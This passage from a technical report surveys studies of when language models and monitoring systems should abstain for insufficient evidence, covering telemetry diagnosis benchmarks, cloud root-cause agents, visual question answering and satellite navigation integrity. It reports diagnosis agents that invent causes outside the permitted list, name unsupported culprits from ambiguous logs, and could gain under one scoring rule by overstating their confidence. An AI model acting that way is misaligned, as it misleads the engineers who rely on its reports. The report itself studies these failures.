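Li and Gu used much less training data, only the payphone problem. They prompted one copy of Qwen3-4B to abstain on unanswerable questions, then trained the original model for ten updates to imitate that copy without the prompt. Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions, including ones on history and advanced science, rose from 47.0% to 86.1%. On answerable questions, correct answers fell from 90.6% to 87.1%, and unnecessary abstentions rose from 0% to 3.2%. Training on a version of the problem with the missing price restored did not improve abstention, so the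 improvement came from the missing information rather than the problem's subject.

Overall accuracy also depended on the training example. Training on six other unanswerable problems, one at a time, gave accuracies between 66.7% and 83.9%, compared with 86.6% for the payphone problem and 66.9% with no training.

More than half of the questions in Li and Gu's test are unanswerable, so trading right answers for correct abstentions looks better there than it would in most monitoring. If only 20 of 1,000 cases had insufficient data, the same rates would produce about 8 more correct abstentions and about 34 fewer right answers. This would still be worthwhile if an unsupported estimate could wreck a turbine, but not if it only sent an engineer to the wrong cabinet.

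Tsvilodub and colleagues noticed that models usually identified the missing information in the first quarter of their reasoning and then continued regardless. They changed the reward to subtract points for reasoning that continues after the model has noted the gap. Across four models, recall on unanswerable questions rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points, and accuracy on answerable ones fell by 3. A simpler penalty for long reasoning lowered accuracy by 9 points. Another language model has to find the sentence where the model notes the gap, so a judge model's errors can affect the training as well as the test.

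### Written questions and changing systems

Most of these tests concern facts or the wording of a question. The information is missing from the start, and the right response stays the same however long the model takes. The questions about outdated information involve facts that changed after a model's training ended, whereas a monitor may have to detect that a reading from 30 seconds ago is too old to rely on. Training on maths problems improved abstention on history questions, but that does not show whether such training would help with a stream of pressure readings.

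One of Arora and colleagues' experiments comes closer. They trained a model to play Minesweeper, in which a player uncovers squares on a grid and loses by hitting a mine. Numbers show how many mines are next to each uncovered square. The model had 12 turns and could stay safe by avoiding mines without finishing the puzzle. When training rewarded only finished puzzles, the model solved 67.4% of puzzles and hit a mine in 17.0%, mostly late in the game, when a risky move was its only chance of a reward. When training also gave half a point for staying safe, the model solved 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%.

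The model had to decide each turn whether the evidence justified another move, as a monitor does when new readings arrive. But the mines never move and the numbers are always correct, whereas a pump can deteriorate between readings and its sensor may be faulty.

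## Controlled tests with incomplete telemetry and sensor evidence

TelemetrySuffBench, the source of the identical logs in the first section, tests whether language models detect when telemetry lacks an essential field. A careful reader can spot a missing fact in a written question, but a missing field can be harder to spot in telemetry, which may run to thousands of lines.

### Detecting a failure without locating it

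Zhu and Pu generated 312 runs of pipelines that update a ticket, a document or an order. Nothing goes wrong in 96 of them. The other 216 form 108 pairs. Both runs in a pair have the same wrong reference, but it enters at a different place in each, for example the planning component in one and the memory component in the other.

Five models read six versions of each run, from the complete log to a bare outline of the steps. With the complete log, the share of faulty runs in which a model found the exact faulty step ranged from 33.8% for Qwen 3.7 Max to 97.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Three of the shorter versions kept the type and status of each step but dropped most of the content. Two of these contained only generic fields from OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording telemetry, and OpenInference, its extension for AI applications.

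On these three versions, the models still detected failures almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 99.5 to 100%. (A positive here is a failed run, not an abstention.) However, they found the faulty step at most 0.5% of the time and named the right component about one time in nine, the rate expected from guessing among nine components. A team could therefore detect failures very reliably but have no basis for deciding what to repair.

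The models seldom abstained on these versions. In 98 to 99% of the faulty runs, they named the step that updated the wrong record, which is where the failure shows up rather than where it started. With the barest outline, which also omits the tools' names and inputs, they abstained in 47.7% of the faulty runs, but in another 38.9% they blamed the final check that had reported the failure.

To find out which fields matter, Zhu and Pu removed one group of fields at a time from 144 faulty runs. Without the field that records each component's choice, every model's accuracy at finding the faulty step fell from between 40 and 100% to zero. When they hid the list of which record each reference stands for, accuracy was between 9 and 66%. When they removed the tools' inputs and the changes the tools made, four of the five models did as well as before or better, and Qwen improved from 40% to at least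 81%.

### Abstaining on identical logs

The abstention test used 72 of the pairs, each in four versions. Two versions kept the field that records the components' choices, so the log showed where the fault began. The other two were ambiguous because they hid this field, which made the logs in a pair identical. The sparse ambiguous version hid as many other fields as possible, and the rich one hid as few as possible. The prompt instructed the models to report insufficient evidence if the log did not support a single origin.

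Zhu and Pu measure the unsupported-estimate rate on the ambiguous logs, which they call the *false-answer rate*, and the *unnecessary-abstention rate* on the answerable logs. They count malformed replies as neither mistake, so a model's recall may be lower than 100% minus its false-answer rate.

On the sparse ambiguous logs, no model gave a valid single answer with any of the four prompts. The table shows results for the rich logs with two of those prompts. One states the rule about insufficient evidence directly, and the other also asks the model to eliminate rival origins before it answers.

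| Model | Unsupported estimates, direct prompt | Same, eliminating rivals | Unnecessary abstentions, direct prompt | Same, eliminating rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 find faults in complete logs equally well, but GPT-5.6 Sol gave more than three times as many unsupported estimates as Claude Opus 5. It also abstained unnecessarily on about a quarter of the answerable logs. Because GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on both measures, a difference in caution alone cannot explain the results.

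The longer prompt, which asked the models to rule out alternatives, helped three of them but also caused unnecessary abstentions, and whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common ambiguous logs are. If 20 of every 1,000 logs were ambiguous, the prompt would prevent about 6 unsupported estimates by GPT-5.6 Sol per 1,000 logs and cause about 95 unnecessary abstentions. It would therefore be worth using only if an unsupported estimate were at least about 16 times as harmful as an unnecessary abstention. For GPT-5.5, it would prevent about 10 unsupported estimates and cause about 40 unnecessary abstentions, so an unsupported estimate would need to be at least about 4 times as harmful.

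The prompt can also make performance worse. Zhu and Pu report the share of all logs, across the four versions, on which a model either named the right origin or correctly abstained. With the prompt, this share rose 12 points to 86.1% for GPT-5.5 and 3.6 points to 97.0% for Claude Opus 5, and barely changed for GPT-5.6 Sol. It fell from 38.0% to 25.9% for DeepSeek and from 38.9% to 26.6% for Qwen. The rates in the table did not change for either of these two models, so the loss must have come from wrong locations, malformed replies or the shorter logs.

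The figures are rough because they come from 72 distinct ambiguous logs. For example, the 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.9% is about 7 to 22%. On a new set of runs from the same generator, eliminating rivals reduced unsupported estimates for every model except Qwen, so even DeepSeek's 100% rate could be lowered. Unnecessary abstentions rose for three models.

### Why extra detail may invite an answer

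The sparse and rich logs are equally ambiguous. If *a* and *b* are the two possible origins, a log should change the odds between them by the factor

Pr(log | *a*) / Pr(log | *b*).

This factor is 1 when the two logs are identical. Adding fields that have the same value in both runs keeps it at 1, so the odds don't change however many are added. Yet DeepSeek and Qwen gave no valid answers on the sparse logs and answered every rich one.

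One plausible explanation is that models judge how complete a log looks instead of whether a rival cause would have produced a different log. Another is that a more detailed log contains more events that look like the cause. The models' answers fit the second explanation fairly well. When they had to eliminate rival causes and still gave an unsupported answer, they mostly named a later step, where the fault took effect or became visible. The gain from removing the tools' inputs also suggests that such detail distracts models from the fault's origin.

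Zhu and Pu did not test these two explanations separately, so both are inferences. The sparse logs may also have made the task too easy, because a log full of blanked-out fields is an obvious candidate for "insufficient evidence". The rich ambiguous logs differ from the rich answerable ones in more than the crucial field, so a model might be reacting to some other cue. Padding a sparse log with harmless routine entries would help separate these effects.

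### What synthetic faults leave out

The main test uses one kind of fault, a wrong reference that takes effect later. Zhu and Pu also tested a second kind, in which a component accepts evidence that it should have checked against other evidence. In 25 runs with this second fault, built from five base cases, GPT-5.6 Sol found 92% of the origins when the logs were complete. Without the field that recorded the decision, it found none of the origins but still detected nearly all the failures. So the field is also needed for a fault other than wrong references, although the sample is small.

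Natural failures are much harder to locate than injected ones. On 218 failed runs from TraceElephant, a public collection from three real agent systems, the five models found the decisive step in 9.6 to 24.3% of cases with the full content and in none without it. Because nobody injected these faults, there are no matched pairs, so Zhu and Pu could not repeat the abstention test on them.

The synthetic pairs test abstention only when the two origins are equally likely and the log contains nothing to distinguish them. Engineers more often have a log that favours one cause, say by 70 to 30, and whether they should name that cause or abstain depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The models also received a closed list of candidate components and steps, and half of the logs in the test were ambiguous. Doing well on this test shows that a model can recognise an exact tie, which is the easiest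 kind of insufficient data to define and perhaps to recognise.

### Agents that have to find the evidence

In the tests above, the model judges one log it is given. A diagnosis agent for cloud software instead chooses what to look up, and may run dozens of queries before it names a cause. If the agent lacks evidence it needs, either the system never recorded it, which only new instrumentation can fix, or the agent never retrieved it, which another query may fix.

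#### Missing logs and measurements

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) withheld one kind of telemetry at a time from six open models. Removing measurements such as processor load typically lowered the models' accuracy at locating the fault by 7 to 15 percentage points. Removing logs lowered their accuracy at identifying the type of fault by up to 13 points.

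Removing *traces*, which record the calls between services, often improved the diagnoses. The share that correctly identified both the location and the type of fault rose by up to 7 percentage points. Riddell and colleagues noticed that models given traces concentrated on which service had called which and overlooked other connections, such as two services running on the same machine. Traces were also long and noisy. Extra detail had a similar effect in TelemetrySuffBench, but the traces were relevant and the models used them badly.

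The task required a ranked list of possible causes, so the experiment shows how lost data affect accuracy, not whether a model would have abstained. An option to abstain would have been useful, because even the best model, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, had the right place and type among its first three guesses in only 36% of cases on one system and 9% on the other.

#### Silence, early fixation and invented causes

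Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, examined how such diagnoses go wrong. They collected 5,000 runs on a simulated train-booking service with known faults. They read all 154 runs in which ThinkDepth.ai, a general research agent, reached a wrong diagnosis. The agent was wrong in 50 of 500 cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its underlying model and in 104 of 500 with Qwen 3.5 Plus.

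| What went wrong | Claude Sonnet 4.6, share of 50 wrong diagnoses | Qwen 3.5 Plus, share of 104 wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent took missing or flat data as a sign of health | 30.0% | 44.2% |
| Agent kept an early hypothesis despite later evidence | 28.0% | 34.6% |
| Agent gave an invented cause outside the permitted list | 82.0% | 20.2% |
| Agent gave up on a source after an error or empty result | 0% | 12.5% |

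The mistake most relevant to this report is assuming that a service is healthy because it reports no errors. A crashed service sends no error messages, and neither does one that is working well. An agent that searches for errors and finds none has learned little unless it also checks that the service is still sending data.

Sonnet invented a cause in 41 of the 500 cases and Qwen in 21, a ratio of about two to one. The percentages, 82% for Sonnet and 20% for Qwen, exaggerate this gap because they are shares of each model's wrong diagnoses, and Sonnet made fewer of those. Invented causes also include any cause outside the list that the agent had to choose from, so some of these answers may be format errors more than departures from the evidence.

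Fixation also affects how agents estimate when a fault began. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that an agent searching a 30-minute window for the start of a failure tended to anchor its answer to the window's boundary.

Failed runs in Lu and colleagues' study were longer than successful ones. With Sonnet, the agent averaged 38 rounds of queries before a wrong diagnosis and 31 before a right one. An operator might treat an unusually long search as a warning, though the study did not test search length as a signal for abstaining.

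Lu and colleagues then added checks based on these mistakes. The agent received an overview of the available data before its first query, went through a list of common oversights, and had to reconcile its final answer with the evidence. Accuracy improved in all 14 combinations of agent, model and test set, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. On one set of 400 incidents, it rose from 43.5% to 52.5%, but the agents used almost twice as much text. The agents gave up less often after an empty result, but they misread the meaning of the data about as often as before. They still had to name a cause for every incident, and almost half of the causes they named in the 400-incident set were wrong.

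#### Right answers without the evidence

Even a correct diagnosis may lack evidence. For *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded 754 real faults in test systems so that every agent could query the same incident. For each fault, they listed the facts an investigator would need to connect the symptom to its cause. GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all of these facts in 33.1% of cases on one system and 29.4% on the other.

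Not all of these diagnoses are lucky guesses, because an agent can sometimes rule out every other explanation without completing the chain of evidence on the list. Still, an engineer who receives such a diagnosis cannot tell from the agent's record whether it is sound. An evaluator also has to decide whether "sufficient data" means the data the agent could have looked up or the data it did look up. The estimates were supported under the first definition, but many were probably unsupported under the second, in which case the agent should have made another query rather than abstained.

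Scoring can make invented causes hard to notice. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) asked models to explain cloud incidents from brief reports, and they often made up plausible causes when the reports contained little detail. When file uploads failed in one incident, the model blamed a generic "backend service, API, or database" issue. The real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. The answer still scored well because the score was based on words shared with the correct explanation, and both texts described the failed uploads in similar terms. The answer "the report does not show the cause" would share fewer words and score lower.

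### Photographs that may not show the answer

Cameras raise the same problem when an object is hidden or outside the frame. For *VB*, Tripathi (2026) photographed everyday scenes and asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is the room number clearly visible in this photo?" Each scene has a second photograph with one physical change, such as moving the object that blocked the number. Each question also has a reversed version. A model therefore cannot do well by always answering "not visible".

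Nine models could answer yes, answer no or abstain. Some scenes in the collection call for abstention, such as a row of mailboxes with nothing to indicate the correct one. But the 300 scored questions all have a definite answer, because "no, the number is not visible" is a correct reading of a blocked view. Every abstention on them is therefore unnecessary, and the scores don't measure how often models abstain when they should (recall).

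| Model | Unnecessary abstentions out of 300 | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78 | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 83.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 80.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 | 79.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 68.4% |

GPT-5's answers were the most accurate, but it ranked fourth overall, partly because it abstained so often. GPT-4o gave about 47 more right answers than GPT-5 and 15 more wrong ones. GPT-5 is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

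The scoring rule does not allow for such a choice. Its main part gives a right answer as many points as the model's stated confidence, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.25. On a yes-or-no question, the better guess is right at least half the time, so a model that states its confidence honestly averages at least 0.25 by answering and never gains by abstaining. A model that is right half the time can raise its average from 0.25 to 0.5 by claiming 100% confidence instead of 50%.

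### Video with fewer frames

In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, with reduced visual evidence. The model answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first from up to 18 still frames and then from 6. Ortiz prompted it to give a confidence figure and to abstain if the frames were insufficient. Ordinary code then discarded answers with confidence below a threshold.

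| Frames | Errors with no threshold | Questions answered at a threshold of 0.71 | Errors at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 18 | 23.6% | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 6 | 27.4% | 53.7% | 9.3% |

The results support a weaker conclusion than Ortiz's claim that the model does not detect when it lacks evidence. Ortiz bases the claim on the model's median confidence, which stayed at 0.9 after it had lost two thirds of the frames. But the error rate rose by only 3.8 percentage points, so most of the lost frames evidently did not matter. Average confidence fell by 3.2 points, which is close to the right amount, and the threshold kept errors at about 9% by rejecting more answers. The threshold of 0.71 would also have rejected one of Ortiz's examples of overconfidence, in which the model wrongly answered, with a confidence of 0.70, that a brown dog held down a white one by "change hand".

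The results by question type are better evidence for Ortiz's concern. For questions about who, what or where, the threshold accepted 81 of 100 answers with either number of frames, but the errors among them rose from about 6 to 11. The threshold became stricter for questions about the order of events, which offset this increase in the average. The numbers are small, but they show how a steady overall error rate can hide cases in which confidence did not fall when evidence was missing.

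Ortiz also measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters. By this measure, confidence did fall less than accuracy when the model had less evidence. When it saw frames from only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, while the average probability of its chosen answer fell only from 87.1% to 86.1%.

### Letting the model decide or applying a threshold

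Ortiz's experiment allows a rough comparison of the two ways to abstain. The prompt told the model it could abstain, but with 18 frames it chose an answer in 296 of the 297 replies that the code could read. About 70 of those answers were wrong. The threshold of 0.71 withheld 105 answers, including about 52 of the wrong ones (74%), and kept 77% of the right ones, whereas the model's own decision withheld almost none of the wrong answers. The model evidently had useful information about its errors and did not act on it, as other models did on Humanity's Last Exam.

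An operator can also adjust the threshold, though perhaps only in coarse steps. This model nearly always output one of a few round figures, so raising the threshold from 0.71 to 0.83 removed only two more answers. Raising it to 0.92 removed another 137 and left 52, one of which was wrong.

A threshold helps only when a model tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and Tripathi's results show that this varies between models with similar accuracy. One measure in *VB* is 0 when ranking a model's answers by confidence is no better than ignoring confidence, and positive when more confident answers are more often right. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.394 and GPT-4o scored 0.144. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.106, so its less confident answers tended to be right more often, and a stricter threshold would probably have made its accepted answers less accurate. These figures cover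 only the questions that each model chose to answer, so they describe a threshold applied as a second filter after the model's own decision.

Zhu and Pu let the models decide whether to give an estimate and did not test a confidence threshold, so the comparison is still missing for telemetry. If two logs are identical but have different origins, an ideal model would be at most 50% confident in either origin, and a 75% threshold would stop every unsupported estimate. But a model that names the visible symptom on every rich log may well be confident in that answer too, and the threshold would then let it through.

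Code can also apply a threshold to the evidence instead of the confidence. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) proposes this for reports that AI agents write about software incidents. A second model checks each claim in a report against the data the agents collected. The score is roughly the share of claims that have support, weighted by how strong each kind of evidence is. A report that scores at least 0.80 is released, one that scores between 0.65 and 0.80 is rewritten, and a lower score restarts part of the investigation. If the budget for new attempts runs out, the report is released with a warning that its evidence is weak.

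Kamelhar tested the method on short factual claims and Wikipedia passages, so its value for telemetry is uncertain. The method can also pass a report whose diagnosis is unsupported. If a report contains nine accurate statements about symptoms and one unsupported statement about the cause, it scores 0.90 with equal weights and passes, even though the engineer will act only on the unsupported statement. Giving inferences less weight than direct observations makes this worse, because the unsupported inference then lowers the score by less. A separate threshold for the claim about the cause would avoid the problem.

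Engineers can catch the gaps they foresee with a simpler check that doesn't use a model. In TelemetrySuffBench, the field that records the components' choices is present in every answerable log and missing from every ambiguous one. A line of code that tested for this field would abstain correctly every time, whereas DeepSeek and Qwen answered every rich ambiguous log. Ortiz similarly recommends tracking the number of frames and how much of the video they cover, instead of relying on confidence to fall when frames are missing. Such checks cannot detect a gap that nobody thought of, or a sensor that keeps sending plausible but false readings.

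## How satellite navigation limits errors that come without warning

A navigation satellite whose clock has drifted keeps sending plausible signals, and a pilot descending through cloud cannot see that the displayed position is wrong. Aviation engineers have therefore developed detailed rules for when a receiver must stop reporting a position. The rules protect *integrity*, which Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011) defines as the trust users can place in the information, including the system's ability to warn them in time when they should not use it.

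An aircraft's satellite navigation receiver calculates how large its position error could plausibly be, because it has no true position to compare with its estimate. It withdraws the position if an error that large would be unsafe.

### Limits on both kinds of mistake

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Alert limit | The largest position error that the operation can tolerate |
| Protection level | The receiver's own upper bound on its error, which the true error should exceed only with a very small, fixed probability |
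| Time to alert | The longest acceptable delay between the error passing the alert limit and a warning reaching the user |
| Integrity risk | The probability that, during an operation, the error exceeds the alert limit while the system is declared usable and no warning arrives in time |
| Availability | The share of time in which the system is usable for the operation, equivalent to coverage |
| Continuity | The probability that a system that is usable at the start of an operation stays usable until the end |

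Integrity risk is the probability of *hazardous misleading information*. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, sets limits on it. *The SBAS Integrity Concept Standardised by ICAO* (Roturier, Chatre and Ventura-Traveset, 2006) gives the figures for a Category I precision approach, in which the pilot follows the guidance down to about 200 feet. The integrity risk must be at most 2 in 10 million per approach, and the warning must arrive within 6 seconds. The alert limit is 40 metres horizontally and 10 to 15 metres vertically. For some en-route flying, the alert limit is 4 nautical miles and the warning may take 5 minutes, so a pilot can cruise with data that would be insufficient for landing.

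Under Chow's rule, an integrity risk limit of 2 in 10 million corresponds to an error penalty of about 5 million. A receiver could meet this limit by never giving a position, so the standards also limit interruptions. *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring* (Dunik and Orejas, 2024) gives a continuity requirement of at most 8 interruptions per million 15-second periods for approaches down to 200 feet. Over a 150-second approach, that allows about a 1 in 12,500 chance of an interruption, which is 400 times the integrity limit. Aviation standards therefore limit errors without warning and interruptions separately instead of combining them into one score.

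### How a receiver checks its own position

A receiver measures its distance to each satellite. It has to work out three coordinates and the error of its own clock, so it needs at least four satellites. A fifth lets it detect a faulty measurement, and a sixth lets it identify which one is faulty. In the method that Dunik and Orejas describe, the receiver repeats these steps for every new set of measurements:

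1. It calculates its position from all the satellites.
2. It recalculates the position several times, leaving out a different satellite each time.
3. It compares each of these positions with the first one. If any difference exceeds a threshold, it raises an alarm. The threshold is high enough that ordinary noise rarely triggers it.
4. For each satellite it left out, it adds the threshold to an error bound for the position calculated without that satellite. The largest of these sums is the protection level.
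5. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, it declares itself unavailable for the operation.

The fourth step works because, if only one satellite is faulty, one of the recalculated positions leaves it out. That recalculated position is probably within its error bound of the true position. If there was no alarm, the position calculated from all the satellites is within the threshold of the recalculated one, so its error is probably no larger than the threshold plus the error bound.

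In a simpler case, four instruments measure the same height, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 2 metres. The average of all four differs from the average of any three by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.58 metres. To keep false alarms to about 4 in a million, the alarm threshold for this difference has to be 4.9 times that, or 2.8 metres. The average of three good instruments is too high by more than 3.6 metres about once in 1,000 times. The protection level is then 2.8 + 3.6 = 6.4 metres. If each instrument is faulty in 1 approach in 10,000, the risk that a fault in any particular one pushes the error past this level without an alarm is about 1 in 10 million.

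Suppose one of the four instruments reads 20 metres too high. The average of all four is then 5 metres too high and about 5 metres above the average of the other three, which triggers the alarm. If the instrument reads only 8 metres too high, the difference is about 2 metres, which is too small to trigger the alarm, but the error in the average is also only about 2 metres, well within the protection level. The bound therefore allows for faults that are too small to detect. Walter, Enge and DeCleene (2012), in *Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel*, contrast this with ordinary GPS correction services, which assume that nothing is wrong unless a check fails.

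If two of the four instruments stop working, the protection level rises to about 13 metres. With an alert limit of 10 metres, the system must then abstain even if the two remaining instruments agree exactly. The protection level depends on the number of measurements, how they are arranged and how large their errors usually are, but not on the measured values. A receiver can therefore abstain either because its measurements disagree or because it has too few good measurements for their agreement to mean much. The language models that named a culprit from an ambiguous log had no check for the second condition.

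Some receivers also get help from the ground. The Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) in North America and EGNOS in Europe have stations at precisely known positions that check the satellites and broadcast corrections, along with a standard deviation for the remaining error. The receiver calculates

protection level = *K* √(Σ *s*ᵢ²*σ*ᵢ²),

where *σ*ᵢ is the standard deviation for satellite *i*, including errors from the atmosphere and the receiver, and *s*ᵢ is how far the position moves when that satellite's distance is wrong by 1 metre. For height, *K* is 5.33, because a normally distributed error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations about once in 10 million times. In an example from Walter and colleagues with eight satellites, the square root is 6.25 metres, so the protection level is 33.3 metres.

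### The Stanford diagram

Evaluators can check protection levels by placing a receiver at a surveyed point, where they know its true position. They usually plot each moment as a point on a *Stanford diagram*, with the true error on the horizontal axis and the protection level on the vertical axis. The bound has failed at any point below the diagonal, where the error is larger than the protection level. The system was available only at points below a horizontal line drawn at the alert limit. A vertical line at the same value separates tolerable errors from dangerous ones.

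The table gives one case from each region for an alert limit of 40 metres, assuming that each error lasts longer than the time to alert. The last column classifies each case using the outcome table from the first section, with abstention as the positive and an error above 40 metres as the condition to detect.

| True error | Protection level | Region | Outcome judged by the error |
|---|---|---|---|
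| 10 m | 25 m | Available, and the bound holds | True negative |
| 30 m | 25 m | Available, but misleading because the bound has failed | True negative |
| 55 m | 25 m | Hazardous misleading information | False negative |
| 10 m | 60 m | Unavailable | False positive |
| 55 m | 60 m | Unavailable | True positive |
| 70 m | 60 m | Unavailable, and the bound has failed | True positive |

The diagram labels cases by the actual error, which may not reflect whether the data were sufficient. In the fourth case, abstaining was correct given the data, although it looks unnecessary because the error was only 10 metres. The protection level was 60 metres, so at the required level of risk, the data could not rule out an error above 40 metres. The data were therefore consistent with both a safe approach and a dangerous one.

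The third case could be either an ordinary error or false confidence, because both produce the same point on the diagram.

The second case did no harm, but a bound still failed. Walter and colleagues also count such cases as hazardous misleading information, because they define the term as any error larger than the protection level. This definition is stricter because the protection level is below the alert limit while the system is available, so any error above the alert limit is also above the protection level.

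### Why testing cannot verify the limit

If each approach independently has probability *p* of a failure, the probability of no failures in *n* approaches is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* approaches without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 2 in 10 million takes about 15 million approaches if none fails, or about 24 million if one does.

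Walter and colleagues put commercial landings in the United States at more than 10 million a year, but only a small fraction are instrument landings in poor visibility. A pilot's own experience is of little use here, because one person flies at most tens of thousands of approaches.

Fixed receivers collect data faster. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) measures WAAS errors every second at dozens of sites. According to the FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026), no error has exceeded the protection level for long enough to count as hazardous since the system opened to the public in August 2000. In the last quarter of 2025, the protection level was at least 2.97 times the largest error at every site.

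This is a good record, but it contains fewer independent trials than measurements, because errors a second apart are nearly the same. Roturier and colleagues treat errors six minutes apart as independent, and there were about 2.2 million six-minute periods from August 2000 to the end of 2025. If errors at all the sites rose and fell together, we could conclude only that the failure rate is below about 1.4 in a million, which is seven times the limit. If 41 sites, the number in the latest report, had operated independently throughout, the record would be long enough to show that the rate is within the limit. The sites share satellites and often the same atmospheric disturbances, so the amount of evidence is between these two cases.

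The limit applies to every approach, including those at the worst time and place, so a low average risk is not enough. Suppose the risk is 1 in 100 million on 99% of approaches and 1 in 100,000 during the storms that affect the other 1%. The average is about 1.1 in 10 million, which meets the limit, but an aircraft landing in a storm faces 50 times the permitted risk. Walter and colleagues allow averaging only over conditions that are rare, unpredictable and impossible for the system to observe. Disturbances of the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere, are certain to happen, so WAAS must meet the limit during them. It can use a low probability only for the short time between the start of a disturbance and its detection.

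The results also depend on which satellites a receiver uses. In the example with eight satellites, a hidden error of 25 metres in one satellite's distance shifts the calculated height by only 4 metres. If the receiver loses a different satellite, one low in the sky, the same error shifts the height by 50 metres. The protection level rises only to 48.6 metres, so the bound fails. Walter and colleagues simulated 3,724 arrangements with a hidden error of this kind. The Stanford diagram looked safe with all the satellites in use, but clearly showed dangerous errors after they removed some. Ground stations can easily catch a 25-metre error if they check each satellite separately, but not if they check only their own calculated positions.

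Tossaint, Samson and colleagues (2006), in *The Stanford – ESA Integrity Diagram*, found the same problem in real signals from a test version of EGNOS. On one day in the Canary Islands, the ordinary diagram showed no failures, while a diagram of every possible combination of satellites showed a huge number. Tossaint and colleagues recommend plotting all combinations, which can produce more than 17 million points for one receiver in one day. This tests many more arrangements, but the 3/*n* rule does not apply to the points because they all come from the same day's satellite faults and atmosphere, and so are not independent trials.

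### Error models and lists of faults

Engineers cannot confirm such a low rate by testing, so they calculate the risk from assumptions. Yan and colleagues name four: how large normal errors are, which errors tend to occur together, which faults can happen, and how likely each fault is. The consistency tests described earlier can partly check the first two, but they reveal little about errors that happen once in 10 million times.

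Walter and colleagues use 3,000 simulated errors to show how fitting a single bell curve can understate the risk of large errors. Most of the errors come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and 100 come from one with a standard deviation of 2. The large errors are so few that the mixture is hard to identify from a graph. An engineer who fitted a single bell curve would get a standard deviation of 1.05 and set the bound at 5.6, expecting errors to exceed it once in 10 million times, but they would actually exceed it about once in 5,800 times.

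Engineers use wider error distributions than normal operation suggests, to be safe. The error sizes that WAAS broadcasts are about three times the normal values, partly to allow for faults that its checks might miss. Without this margin, a protection level of 33 metres could be about 11 metres.

Guarding against errors that come without warning makes satellite navigation unavailable more often. *Jackknife ARAIM* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) simulated receivers around the world that used GPS and its European counterpart, Galileo, with errors modelled on real data. Galileo's errors include occasional large ones, and a bell curve wide enough to cover them raised the vertical protection level above 60 metres. A bound that followed the errors' actual distribution kept it below 40 metres, and the system could operate with a 35-metre alert limit more than 92% of the time. Better knowledge of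 the errors therefore reduced abstentions without raising the permitted risk.

Guarding against these errors makes the service less available during storms. When WAAS detects a disturbance in the ionosphere, it broadcasts larger error estimates, and receivers stop supporting the most demanding approaches. On 12 October 2025, a magnetic storm reduced this service across Canada for about ten hours. At Barrow in Alaska, the service for approaches down to 200 feet was unavailable for about 1% of the last quarter of 2025. In that quarter, 95% of the vertical errors measured there were below 2 metres, against an alert limit of 35 metres. Judging by the measured errors, most of these abstentions were probably unnecessary. India's equivalent system, GAGAN, can lose far more precision. Coordinates' *GNSS SBAS constellation specific monthly analysis summary April 2026* (2026) reports vertical protection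 levels near 200 metres during disturbed conditions.

The WAAS engineers wrote a *threat model* that describes each fault, how large its effect can be and how likely it is. It covers faults in satellites' clocks and signals, disturbances in the atmosphere, reflections near the ground stations, and errors in the software that combines the measurements. The engineers give each fault a share of the total risk and must show that the system keeps the fault's risk within that share. Intuition is unreliable for deciding which faults to leave out, because even a fault that happens once a century has a probability of about 1.1 in a million in any given hour, which is too high to ignore.

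The argument fails if an unlisted fault occurs, because the calculation gives that fault no probability. In the example with four instruments, the protection level depends on at most one being faulty. If all four read 20 metres too high, every average is 20 metres too high and there is no alarm. The system still reports a protection level of 6.4 metres, although its error is about three times that.

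Between 28 May and 2 June 2002, a wrong GPS correction for the ionosphere caused errors of up to 16 metres in the distances that single-frequency receivers measured to several satellites at once. Older receivers' checks assumed that only one satellite would fail at a time. Newer methods account for simultaneous faults and estimate the remaining risk from combinations too unlikely to check, but they cover only combinations of known faults.

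Deliberate attacks are harder to account for, because they don't occur at a stable rate. Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact* warns that forged correction messages can cause large errors with no upper bound. EGNOS adds a checksum to each message to detect accidental damage, but a forger can calculate a valid checksum for a false message.

### What carries over to learned estimators and language models

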